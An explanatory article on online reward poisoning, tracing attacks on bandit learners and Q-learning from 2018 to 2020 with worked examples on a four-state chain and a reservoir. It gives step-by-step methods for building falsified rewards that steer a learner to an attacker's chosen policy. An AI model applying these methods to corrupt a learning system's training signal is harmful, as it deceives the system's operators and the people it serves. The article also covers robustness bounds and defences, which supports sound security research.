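# Online reward poisoning: steering Q-learning and unknown learners toward a chosen policy

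## How an attacker changes what a reinforcement learner learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program (the agent, or the learner) takes an action, observes what follows, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many steps, it learns to favor actions that bring more reward. The reward is the only information it gets about what its designers want, so anyone who can change the reward can change what it learns.

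In reward poisoning, an attacker alters a learner's rewards during training so that it learns behaviour the attacker chose. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) groups it with attacks that change the learner's actions before they take effect and attacks that change how the environment responds. All three happen during training. Unlike poisoning, attacks on finished policies leave the policy unchanged. For example, an attacker can change a few pixels in a video game frame so that a trained player makes the wrong move.

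Poisoning rewards online is harder than poisoning a stored batch of past experience, because the attacker must decide what each reward will be as it arrives, without knowing what the learner will do next. With a stored batch, the attacker can inspect all the data before changing any of it.

An attacker's opportunity is easiest to see where rewards come from people. A recommender system can treat clicks, purchases or viewing time as reward, and a conversational system can use the length of a conversation or the mood of the user's replies. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) imagine a chatbot that compliments a user, gets an angry reply and records a negative reward. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) imagine a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to raise a product's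 ranking on a platform. Zhang and colleagues also cite a real event from 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist and misogynistic remarks, but they give no evidence that Tay learned from a reward signal. The episode is therefore rather weak evidence about reward poisoning, though it is good evidence that users will gang up on a learning system.

### States, values and the Q-learning update

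Nearly all the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a set of transition probabilities. At each step, the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a next state s′ whose probability depends only on s and a (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

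The learner tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives discounting two jobs. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reward that comes soon. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a learner 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away. With γ = 0 the learner would care about the next reward and nothing else.

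A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the discounted sum of rewards the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The optimal Q-values assume that the learner follows the best possible policy afterwards. They satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the state it leads to. A policy is greedy with respect to a table of Q-values, accurate or not, if it takes the action with the highest value in each state. A policy that is greedy with respect to the optimal Q-values is optimal.

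Q-learning estimates the optimal values from experience alone. The learner keeps a Q-table, one number for each action in each state, and corrects one entry per step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and it drops out if the episode has ended. The square bracket is the temporal-difference error: what the step now suggests the action is worth, less what the table held before. The step size α sets how much of that error the learner absorbs. (Textbooks often write the temporal-difference error as δ. In the literature on reward poisoning δ stands for the attacker's perturbation, and it does so throughout what follows.)

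To learn about actions that look bad, the learner has to try them now and then. It usually does this through ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest entry, and with probability ε it picks uniformly among all actions, including that one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the action with the lower entry on average one step in twenty.

### The chain

Zhang and colleagues use one small environment throughout their paper. It has four ordinary states in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, with a goal to the right of state 4. The learner can move left or right in each state, but a wall blocks the move left from state 1, so the learner stays where it is. Every move gives a reward of −0.1. Reaching the goal adds 1 and ends the episode, so the move into it gives 0.9 in total. This reading reproduces the perturbation thresholds in the paper. Each episode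 starts in state 4. The learner discounts at γ = 0.9, explores with ε = 0.1, starts with all Q-values at zero and uses a constant step size of α = 0.9.

The optimal policy is to move right in every state. The attacker wants the learner to move right in states 2, 3 and 4 but keep moving left into the wall in state 1. This small change is hard to teach because a learner that behaves sensibly starts at the far end of the chain and rarely visits state 1.

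### Where the attacker stands

The attacker sits between the environment and the learner. One round of the interaction runs as follows.

1. The learner, in state s with its current Q-table, picks an action a by the ε-greedy rule.
2. The environment moves to a next state s′ and produces the true reward r.
3. The attacker observes the step, chooses a perturbation δ, and changes the reward to r + δ.
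4. The learner receives s′ and r + δ and makes its Q-learning update.
5. If the episode has ended, the environment puts the learner back at a starting state.

The attacker cannot move the learner, choose its actions or touch its table. The one instrument is δ, and even that has a limit, the perturbation cap Δ: at every step t the perturbation δ_t must satisfy |δ_t| ≤ Δ. Under attack the update becomes

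Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

so the perturbation enters through the temporal-difference error, and the corrected entry comes out exactly αδ away from where it would otherwise have landed. A learner with a large step size therefore gives the attacker more leverage per step. At α = 0.9 nine-tenths of each perturbation goes straight into the table; at α = 0.1 one-tenth does.

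Suppose the learner is in state 1 of the chain, partway through training, and its table values are 0.20 for left and 0.35 for right. The learning rate and discount factor are both 0.9. The learner explores by moving left into the wall, so it stays in state 1, where the best entry is 0.35, and receives the true reward of −0.1. The temporal-difference error is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.015, and the value for left rises to 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.2135, still well below the value for right. If the attacker adds 0.2 to the same reward, the value for left rises by a further 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, to 0.3935, which is above the value for right. Any bonus a little over 0.15 would have been enough.

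The attacker can also work from the other side and punish the action it dislikes.

| Experience in state 1 | Perturbation | Left afterwards | Right afterwards | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left into the wall | 0 | 0.2135 | 0.35 | right |
| Moves left into the wall | +0.2 | 0.3935 | 0.35 | left |
| Moves right to state 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | right |
| Moves right to state 2 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | left |

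The flip does not last without further poisoning. If the attacker stops after the second row, the learner pushes left again on its next greedy step, receives the true reward of −0.1, and lowers the entry for left to about 0.27, below the entry for right. To keep the entry for left at 0.35, the attacker has to add 0.135 to the reward at every push against the wall: 0.1 to cancel the −0.1 reward and 0.035 to offset discounting.

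The extra reward at the wall also raises the best entry in state 1 from 0.35 to 0.3935, and the updates for state 2 use that entry. The next time the learner moves left from state 2, that move will look slightly better than it should. This works slightly against the rest of the attacker's plan, which is for the learner to move right in state 2.

### What the attacker wants

The target policy is the behaviour the attacker wants from the learner. (Textbooks use the same phrase in an unrelated sense, for the policy that a learner evaluates while following a different one.) In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the attacker names a set π†(s) of acceptable actions for each state s. If the set contains every action, the attacker does not care what the learner does in that state. The remaining states are the target states, and k is the number of them. In the chain as published, the attacker cares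 about all four ordinary states, so k = 4. An attacker who cared only about the wall would have k = 1. Many real attackers would presumably care about only a few states out of a great many, and the speed of the best adaptive attacks depends heavily on k.

Because the learner acts from its Q-table, a target policy picks out a set of tables. A table belongs to the target set, written Q†, if in every target state the best acceptable action has a strictly higher entry than the best unacceptable one:

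max over a in π†(s) of Q(s, a) > max over a not in π†(s) of Q(s, a), for every target state s

Only the order of the entries matters, so the values can be wildly wrong, and the attacker doesn't need to make the learner believe any particular falsehood about the size of the rewards. When the attacker names exactly one action in each target state, Q† is also a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two successful tables is also successful. This can fail when a state has several acceptable actions, because averaging two tables that favor different acceptable actions can leave an unacceptable one with the highest value.

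The same mathematics describes a helpful teacher who adjusts rewards so that a learner finds a good policy sooner, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The definitions allow the target policy to be a good one.

### What the attacker sees and knows

A non-adaptive attack chooses its perturbation using only the state, the action and the next state. The learner therefore faces an altered but stable reward function, because the attack changes the reward for a given step in the same way throughout training. An adaptive attack also uses what the learner has learned so far, which for a Q-learner means its current Q-table. In the example above, an adaptive attacker can see that left has a Q-value of 0.20 and right has 0.35, work out that a bonus of just over 0.15 is enough, and add that amount, whereas a non-adaptive attacker has to fix the amount beforehand.

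*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the word "adaptive" differently. Its "adaptive target attack" penalises the learner according to how far its action is from the target action. This penalty is a fixed function of state and action, so the attack is non-adaptive in the sense used by Zhang and colleagues.

How much an attacker knows is separate from whether it adapts. A white-box attacker knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper also knows the learner's algorithm and its Q-table at every step, and lacks only the outcomes of future random draws. A non-adaptive attack can also need white-box knowledge, because choosing one fixed falsification that works generally requires solving the environment first.

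A black-box attacker starts without knowledge of the environment and sees only states, actions and rewards as they occur. Papers differ on what it knows about the learner. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that it does not know the learner's algorithm. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) also calls its attacker black-box, but that attacker can rely on the learner to build a model of the environment and plan optimistically with it.

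An attacker who does not know the algorithm still needs some assumption about the learner, because a program that ignored its rewards would be immune to any falsification of them. The usual assumption is that the learner has no regret. Regret is the learner's total shortfall against the best policy. Over K episodes it is

Regret(K) = Σ [ value of the best policy − value of the policy the learner used ]

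with one term per episode. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average shortfall per step shrinks toward zero. The name is slightly misleading, since the total usually keeps rising. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved that a version of Q-learning has regret of order √T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors: four times the training brings about twice the total regret and half the average. Their version adds a bonus to the update for each action, large for actions the learner has seldom tried and shrinking as it tries them more. Belomestny and colleagues give the same √T growth for UCBVI, a model-based algorithm that matches the theoretical lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

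A learner that reliably finds the best policy under the rewards it receives will also find the best policy under false rewards supplied by an attacker. The 2021 attack on unknown learners exploits this.

Plain ε-greedy Q-learning, the victim in Zhang and colleagues, does not qualify, because with ε fixed it keeps making random mistakes at a constant rate and its regret grows in proportion to time. It can also take extremely long to find the best policy, as Jin and colleagues illustrate with an environment that works like a combination lock. An episode has H steps, and the learner earns a reward only if it picks the one right action at each of the first H/2. Until that happens, every reward is zero, so a Q-table that started at zero stays at zero and the learner chooses actions at random. With A actions to choose from, it succeeds in a given episode with probability at most A^(−H/2). With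 two actions and 40 steps, the first success takes about a million episodes. The 2020 and 2021 victims are therefore different kinds of learner, and a theorem about one does not automatically cover the other, even though both may be called Q-learning.

### Two ways to count the cost

Zhang and colleagues measure speed. Their cost is the expected number of rounds at which the learner's Q-table lies outside the target set,

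J = E Σ 1[Q_t ∉ Q†]

where the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the bracket holds and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all steps t. These are the off-target rounds. An attack is feasible, in their terms, if J is finite over an infinite run: at some point the learner comes over to the target policy and stays. Nothing in J records how much the attacker spent. The cap Δ limits each perturbation, but a cap of 0.2 over 100,000 steps still leaves room for 20,000 in all.

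Total perturbation is the sum of |δ_t| over all steps. An attacker may want to keep it low because each falsification costs money, as when a seller buys fake purchases, or because large distortions might attract notice.

The number of off-target rounds and the total perturbation do not determine each other. An attack might bring the learner to the target policy within a few dozen steps but then have to change the reward by 0.135 every time the learner pushes against the wall, so off-target rounds stay low while total perturbation grows for as long as training lasts. If the attacker does nothing, total perturbation is zero and every round is off-target. The Fast Adaptive Attack of 2020 has a proven bound on off-target rounds, but it keeps perturbing rewards after it has succeeded, so the bound does not show how large its total perturbation will be.

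Rakhsha and colleagues measure an attack by adding the size of the perturbation at each step to a penalty λ if the learner's action departs from the target policy, then averaging over all steps and all learners. The penalty counts off-target actions, whereas J counts rounds in which the learner's table disagrees with the target policy. On the chain, the two counts can differ greatly. Suppose a learner with ε = 0.1 has found the optimal policy and is not attacked. Its table favours right in state 1, so all 100,000 rounds are off-target. But only about 5,000 of its actions are off-target, because it almost never visits state 1 and follows the target policy in the other states except when it explores. A learner that the attacker has converted perfectly has no off-target rounds, but it still takes about 5,000 off-target actions because it explores just as often. Counting actions makes more sense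 for no-regret learners, whose mistakes become rarer with time.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* sets two separate requirements for a successful attack. Over T episodes, the learner must follow the target policy in all but a vanishing fraction, and the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards must grow more slowly than T.

Success does limit the total perturbation if the attacker leaves the reward for every target action unchanged and falsifies only the others. The attacker then perturbs a reward only when the learner takes an off-target action, so the total perturbation cannot exceed the number of such actions times the largest single perturbation. Rakhsha and colleagues build on an attack of this form. It does not help with the chain as it stands, because an ε-greedy learner keeps exploring and the attacker may have to keep perturbing rewards in response.

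## 2018 and 2019: first attacks on bandits and on Q-learning

The first online attacks targeted learners for multi-armed bandits, which are simpler than Q-learning. A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with actions but no states. The learner repeatedly picks one of the same K actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward each time. A news site might treat each article as an arm and each click as a reward. The learner tries to find the arm with the highest mean reward without choosing the others too often.

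Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, put an attacker between a bandit learner and its rewards. The attacker wants the learner to pull an inferior target arm almost every time. Neither knows the mean rewards. If the attacker did, it could make the target arm look best by waiting until the learner pulled another arm, then subtracting slightly more than the amount by which that arm's mean exceeds the target arm's. A learner whose regret over T pulls grows like log T would then pull the other arms only about log T times, and the attacker would change rewards only on those pulls. Raising the target arm's reward would also work, but the attacker would have to do so on nearly every pull, and total perturbation would grow in proportion to T.

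### Holding the averages down

An attacker who does not know the gaps can work from the learner's averages. An ε-greedy bandit learner keeps a running average of the rewards from each arm and, when it is not exploring, pulls the arm with the highest average. The attacker sees every pull and every reward it passes on, so it can compute the same averages. Jun and colleagues' attack leaves the target arm alone. When the learner pulls any other arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to keep that arm's average at or below

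(target arm's average) − 2b(N), where b(N) = σ √[ (2/N) log(π²KN² / 3p) ]

Here N is the number of times the learner has pulled the target arm, σ is the scale of the noise, and p is the risk of failure the attacker accepts. With high probability, the target arm's average stays within b(N) of its true mean. The average might be too high by b(N) now and too low by nearly as much later, so the attacker needs a margin of twice b(N) to keep it above the other arms' averages.

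Suppose the target arm averages 0.3 and the margin is 0.1, so the ceiling for other arms is 0.2. Another arm has averaged 0.2 over nine pulls with falsified rewards, and its tenth pull yields 1.0. The ten rewards can total at most 2.0, but they would total 2.8 if the tenth were left unchanged, so the attacker subtracts 0.8 from it.

The learner in this analysis explores with probability proportional to 1/t at step t, so it tries each inferior-looking arm about log T times. The attacker's total perturbation is then of order log T times the sum of the gaps, plus a smaller term for noise. If the learner explored with a fixed probability ε, as the Q-learner on the chain does, the total perturbation would grow in proportion to T.

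The other victim is UCB (upper confidence bound), which pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus of 3σ√(log t / n), where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. An arm's bonus keeps growing while it is not pulled, so the attacker lowers the arm's average by a further margin m to delay its next pull. Each non-target arm then gets at most about 2 + (9σ²/m²) log T pulls. With m of the same order as σ, total perturbation again grows like log T. If the attacker knows T in advance, it can choose m of order σ√(log T) and reduce the total to about Kσ√(log T), whose growth does not depend on the gaps.

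In simulations with two arms, Jun and colleagues made an ε-greedy learner pull the worse arm 9,994 times in 10,000, compared with 6 times without the attack. Under attack, a UCB learner pulled the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 times without the attack.

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know T could do as well against UCB. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that it can. The attacker makes the margin 1.1 times larger each time the learner pulls the unwanted arm again, and the total change to the rewards stays on the order of √(log T). Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. For ε-greedy with 1/t exploration, Zuo proved that the total change must be at least on the order of the gap times log T, so Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy is essentially optimal.

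All these attacks assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward, which is unrealistic where a reward is a click or a star rating. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) keeps rewards bounded and lets the attacker insert fake pulls during learning, and the amount of poisoning needed stays logarithmic. An attacker who can insert fake data only before the learner starts needs much more of it. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) finds that attacking UCB this way takes on the order of T^(2/3) fake samples, up to a logarithmic factor, and that the attacks needing the fewest samples use some of them to promote the target arm.

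### A bandit learner whose algorithm is unknown

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the learner's algorithm. Their attacker averages the rewards it sees before falsifying them and estimates each gap from those averages. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts the estimated gap plus the error margins b for both arms. The margins are wide early on, so the attacker subtracts more than it needs to. As data accumulate, the amount subtracted settles near the true gap.

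The attack works on any learner with regret of order log T, because such a learner will find whichever arm looks best. Liu and Shroff call it adaptive, but it adapts to the environment without using the learner's current estimates. The table shows how total perturbation grows, omitting constants and smaller terms.

| Attack | Learner | Total perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | ε-greedy with 1/t exploration | (sum of gaps) × log T |
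| Jun and colleagues | UCB, T unknown | (sum of gaps + Kσ) × log T |
| Jun and colleagues | UCB, T known | Kσ√(log T) |
| Zuo | UCB, T unknown | Kσ√(log T) |
| Liu and Shroff | any with log T regret | (sum of gaps + an error margin per arm) × log T |

Liu and Shroff's attack works without knowing the learner's algorithm. In their simulations, it needed slightly more total perturbation than Jun and colleagues' attack against ε-greedy, and much more against UCB. They concluded that no good bandit algorithm can withstand online poisoning by an attacker who sees each pull before choosing the falsification and has no limit on total perturbation. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tests modified learners against Jun and colleagues' attack with total perturbation limited to 25 over 5,000 steps, and finds that they still settle on the best arm.

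### What states change

A bandit learner can pull any arm at any step, but a Q-learner can try only the actions available in its current state. The attacker can falsify only the reward for the step the learner has just taken, so it must wait until the learner reaches state 1 of the chain to change what it learns about that state. A learner that already favours right in states 2, 3 and 4 reaches state 1 before the goal in only about one episode in 7,200.

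Lessons also interfere with each other, as the bonus at the wall did with the lesson for state 2. *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (Ma, 2021) gives this as the reason attacks on sequential learners need planning over the whole training run. Contextual bandits are an intermediate case, in which the learner sees some information, such as a user's profile, before each choice, but the choice does not affect who comes next. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) describes an offline attack on these learners that alters stored rewards all at once.

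### Four attackers and one restriction

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, took up Q-learning itself. They write in terms of costs, which the learner minimises. A cost is just a negative reward, so the best action is now the one with the lowest Q-value. They sort attackers by what they know at time t:

- An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities, the true cost of every action in every state, and all states and actions so far.
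- A peer attacker knows what the learner has observed: the states, actions and true costs so far.
- An ignorant attacker knows only the past costs.
- A blind attacker knows nothing.

The omniscient attacker has white-box access to the environment, and the peer attacker has black-box access. None of the four definitions gives the attacker the learner's Q-table, although a peer attacker who also knew the update rule, the step sizes and the starting table could reconstruct it. The definitions cover only what the attacker knows, so even an omniscient attacker may be able to make only small changes, or to falsify costs in only a few states.

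Huang and Zhu then consider only "stealthy" attacks, in which the learner receives the same false cost every time it takes the same action in the same state. In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter that extends this work, Huang and Zhu (2020) let the false cost depend on the next state as well, which makes stealthy attacks the same as non-adaptive ones. Ma uses "stealth" for two other properties, small perturbations and infrequent ones, but an attack that is stealthy in Huang and Zhu's sense may make large and frequent ones.

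### Why Q-learning still converges

Under a stealthy attack, the learner is in effect solving an ordinary Markov decision process that happens to have the wrong costs. Write c̃(s, a) for the false cost. The table the learner is heading for must satisfy the Bellman equation with c̃ in place of the true cost:

Q(s, a) = c̃(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the minimum over actions a′. Treat the right-hand side as an operation that turns one table into another. Apply it to two different tables and the false costs cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Only the discounted future terms remain, so the largest difference between the tables shrinks by at least a factor of γ. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one table that the operation leaves unchanged. Random transitions add noise to each update, but the noise averages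 out if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). Q-learning therefore converges to that one table with probability 1.

The proof covers a version of Q-learning that updates every Q-table entry at every iteration from simulated transitions. The analysis therefore leaves out the time a learner would need to reach each state, and the theorem shows what the learner converges to but not how long it takes.

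The same argument limits how far an attacker can move the destination. Let d be the largest change to any cost and x the largest resulting change to any Q-value. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the false one gives x ≤ γx + d, and so

x ≤ d / (1 − γ)

This is a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The 2020 chapter calls it "No Butterfly Effect". With γ = 0.9 the multiple is 10, which still gives the attacker a fair amount of influence over the output.

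### The robust region

Huang and Zhu illustrate the theory with a hydroelectric reservoir. At each of three water levels, the operator can shut or open the valve that feeds the turbine. Opening the valve earns money from electricity, which counts as a negative cost. Shutting it at the maximum level risks an overflow. With γ = 0.8, the true costs and the Q-values the learner reaches without an attack are as follows.

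| Water level | Cost if shut | Cost if open | Q-value if shut | Q-value if open | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 30 | −5 | 8.71 | −26.61 | open |
| Medium | 6 | −10 | −15.48 | −27.19 | open |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | −19.12 | −15.30 | shut |

The attacker wants the valve shut at the maximum level and no change elsewhere. Two Q-tables can be arbitrarily close and still yield different policies if they lie on opposite sides of a tie between actions, so the learner's protection depends on how far its own table is from the nearest tie the attacker needs to cross. At the maximum level the two Q-values are 35.32 apart, and the attacker could close that gap by moving each of them 17.66 toward the other. By the Lipschitz bound, moving a Q-value by 17.66 requires changing some cost by at least (1 − 0.8) × 17.66 = 3.532.

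Any stealthy attack that changes every cost by less than 3.532 will therefore fail. Huang and Zhu use the term "robust region" for the set of false costs within this distance of the true ones. In general, the region's radius is (1 − γ) times the distance from the true Q-table to the nearest table that yields the target policy. Zhang and colleagues later extended the bound to attacks that vary over time and used it to derive thresholds for the perturbation cap.

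### Reaching a chosen policy

False costs outside the robust region do not necessarily succeed. For that, Huang and Zhu give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Let V†(s) be the long-run false cost of following the target policy from state s. The learner adopts the target policy if and only if, for every state s and every action a that is not the target action there,

c̃(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V†(s′) > V†(s)

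In words, deviating once and then returning to the target policy must always cost more than never deviating.

The condition shows that the robust region is conservative in the reservoir example. To get the valve shut at the maximum level, the attacker must be able to change costs by more than 17.66, even if it falsifies all six. That is five times the region's radius of 3.532, so the learner is still safe from this attack between 3.532 and 17.66, where the bound gives no guarantee.

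An attacker can also use the condition to choose false costs. Suppose it wants the valve shut at the maximum level and open at the other two, which would both risk an overflow and drain the reservoir when it is low. It can pick any false costs for the target actions, say 3, 2 and 1 from the highest level to the lowest. The long-run costs V† are then 15, 7.14 and 5. The other false costs must be above 7.4 for opening at the maximum level, −2.34 for shutting at the medium level and −0.66 for shutting at the minimum. An attacker who can set every cost freely can therefore install any policy. One who wants to change the costs as little as possible can minimise the sum of squared changes subject to these inequalities, a convex problem that standard software solves. Both methods require the transition probabilities, so they suit an omniscient attacker.

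Often an attacker can falsify costs in only some of the states. It can influence the learner's choices in the other states only indirectly, by changing the future costs the learner expects. Suppose the target policy is the same, but the attacker can falsify costs only at the maximum level. It can induce the policy by reporting a cost of 9 for shutting the valve there and 39 for opening it. The learner then shuts the valve at the maximum level. At the minimum level, where every cost is still true, it switches from shutting the valve to opening it, because a shut valve refills the reservoir and a full reservoir now has a high cost.

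Huang and Zhu give a test for when such indirect control is possible regardless of the true costs. Their matrix H describes how each false cost for a target action affects the inequalities in the states the attacker does not control. If some vector x makes every entry of Hx negative, the attacker can satisfy all those inequalities by using a large enough multiple of x as its false costs. It can then raise the costs of the other actions in the states it does control. H depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. For an attacker who controls the maximum and medium levels of the reservoir, H is the single row (−0.59, −0.48), so any x with two positive entries works. The multiple may have to be very large, so the test gives no guarantee to an attacker with a perturbation cap.

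The 2020 chapter finds that the effect of a false cost spreads similarly in temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a fixed policy without trying to improve it. In a random walk over 20 states, Huang and Zhu raised the cost of the last state from 1 to 20. The learner was fitting one quadratic curve to the values of all 20 states, so the false cost distorted the estimates even for distant states. The error that an attack adds still obeys the 1/(1 − γ) bound when sizes are measured with suitable weights.

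### What consistency gains and what it gives up

Because a stealthy attack never changes, the attacker can work out the result before training starts. A learner that compares its own records also finds nothing odd, since the same action in the same state always has the same cost. Costs that shift for no visible reason can give an attacker away. But anyone who knows roughly what an overflow should cost would notice a cost of 39 for opening the valve when the reservoir is full.

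In exchange for stealth, the attacker can no longer adapt to the learner's progress. Jun and colleagues' attacker subtracts only what the learner's current averages require, but a stealthy attacker has to apply the same falsification on every visit, whether the learner is close to adopting the target policy or adopted it long ago. It also cannot reward the learner for moving left along the chain until it reaches state 1, teach it to push against the wall, and then withdraw the reward for moving left. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues regard Huang and Zhu's setting as a restricted form of reward poisoning, and they argue that the restriction severely slows the attack.

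## 2020: what a fixed perturbation can force, and why it can take exponentially long

Huang and Zhu's robust region protects a learner from an attacker who falsifies each cost in the same way every time. An attacker who varies the falsification, perhaps after reading the Q-table, might do more damage with equally small perturbations. Zhang and colleagues proved that it cannot push the Q-values any farther. If no perturbation exceeds the cap Δ, then whatever the attacker does, every entry in the table eventually satisfies

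Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q_t(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

where Q* is the table of optimal Q-values under the true rewards.

### Why the Q-values stay in a box

The usual convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply here, because an attacker who keeps changing the perturbation may prevent the Q-table from ever converging. The proof instead uses two imaginary learners. Both start with the real learner's Q-table and go through the same states and actions with the same step sizes. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other the true reward minus Δ.

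The real learner's table always lies between the other two. The Q-learning update is a weighted average of the old entry and the new estimate, r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′). As long as the step size is at most 1, raising the reward or any entry in the table never lowers the result. So if the upper learner's entries are at least as high as the real learner's before a step, they remain so after it, and the same reasoning keeps the lower learner's entries from rising above the real learner's.

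The imaginary learners' rewards follow a fixed rule, so their tables do converge. Adding Δ to every reward adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ) to every Q-value. The real table ends up between their two limits, to within a margin that shrinks to zero.

The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that its step sizes shrink in the way Huang and Zhu's convergence proof also requires. The argument still works for the learner on the chain, which uses a constant step size, because its moves and rewards have no noise to average out.

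Zhang and colleagues call the bounds tight, since an attacker can reach them by always adding or always subtracting Δ. This is true if the interaction never ends. On the chain, adding Δ to every reward raises the value of moving right from state 4 by only Δ, because that move ends the episode. The bounds are still valid there, but they overstate what the attacker can do.

### Caps that are too small

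As in the reservoir example, the attacker has to close the gap between two Q-values. It can move each by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so any gap wider than 2Δ/(1 − γ) is safe. This gives two thresholds for the cap:

Δ1 = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the runner-up

Δ2 = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap, over all target states, between the best action and the best acceptable action

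If the cap is below Δ1, the learner eventually adopts the optimal policy in every state despite the attack. If the cap is below Δ2, the attack eventually fails in at least one target state, though it may still keep the learner from settling on the optimal policy. The formula for Δ2 gave the reservoir's radius of 3.532.

We can compute the chain's optimal values by applying the Bellman equation backward from the goal. Moving right from state 4 is worth 0.9, so moving right from state 3 is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71, and so on.

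| State | Value of right | Value of left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.539 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.247 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.247 | 0.1385 |

The smallest gap is at the wall, so Δ1 = 0.05 × 0.1385 = 0.0069. The wall is also the only place where the attacker wants to change the optimal policy, so Δ2 has the same value. If the attacker also wanted the learner to move left from state 4, Δ2 would be 0.05 × 0.361 = 0.018. An attacker with a cap of 0.01 might disturb the learner at the wall but could not make it learn the whole target policy.

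The guarantee is weak because it covers reward changes only up to 0.0069, while an ordinary move carries a penalty of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best actions are better than the alternatives by wide margins. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margins tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's cap doesn't grow with the rewards.

### Building false rewards that work

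Zhang and colleagues also give a cap that is always large enough:

Δ3 = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap, over all target states, between the best unacceptable action and the best acceptable one

(A state where an acceptable action is already best counts as zero.) On the chain, this is 0.95 × 0.1385 = 0.132. With any larger cap, the attacker can use a non-adaptive attack that it works out before training begins:

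1. Compute the optimal table Q* from the true rewards and transition probabilities.
2. In each target state, raise the entries for acceptable actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the others by the same amount. Leave all other states alone. Call the result Q′.
3. Find the rewards for which Q′ would be the optimal table. By the Bellman equation, the false reward for action a in state s is Q′(s, a) minus γ times the expected best entry of Q′ in the next state.
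4. Whenever the learner takes that action in that state, add the difference between the false reward and the true one.

Step 2 changes the gap between the two actions' entries by 2Δ/(1 + γ), which is enough to reverse their order when Δ is greater than Δ3. The attack also stays within its cap. Changing an entry by Δ/(1 + γ) changes the required reward by the same amount, and changes in the next state's entries add at most γ times as much, so the total is at most (1 + γ) × Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ.

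With a cap of 0.2, the shift on the chain is 0.2/1.9 = 0.105.

| Move | Optimal value | New value | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, left | 0.247 | 0.352 | +0.135 |
| State 1, right | 0.385 | 0.280 | −0.200 |
| State 2, left | 0.247 | 0.141 | −0.075 |
| State 2, right | 0.539 | 0.644 | +0.011 |
| State 3, left | 0.385 | 0.280 | −0.200 |
| State 3, right | 0.710 | 0.815 | +0.011 |
| State 4, left | 0.539 | 0.434 | −0.200 |
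| State 4, right | 0.900 | 1.005 | +0.105 |

At the wall, pushing left is now worth 0.352 and leaves the learner in the same state, so the false reward must be 0.352 − 0.9 × 0.352 = 0.035. The true reward is −0.1, so the attacker adds 0.135. Moving right is now worth 0.280 and leads to a state worth 0.644, so its false reward must be 0.280 − 0.9 × 0.644 = −0.3. The attacker therefore subtracts 0.2, the most its cap allows.

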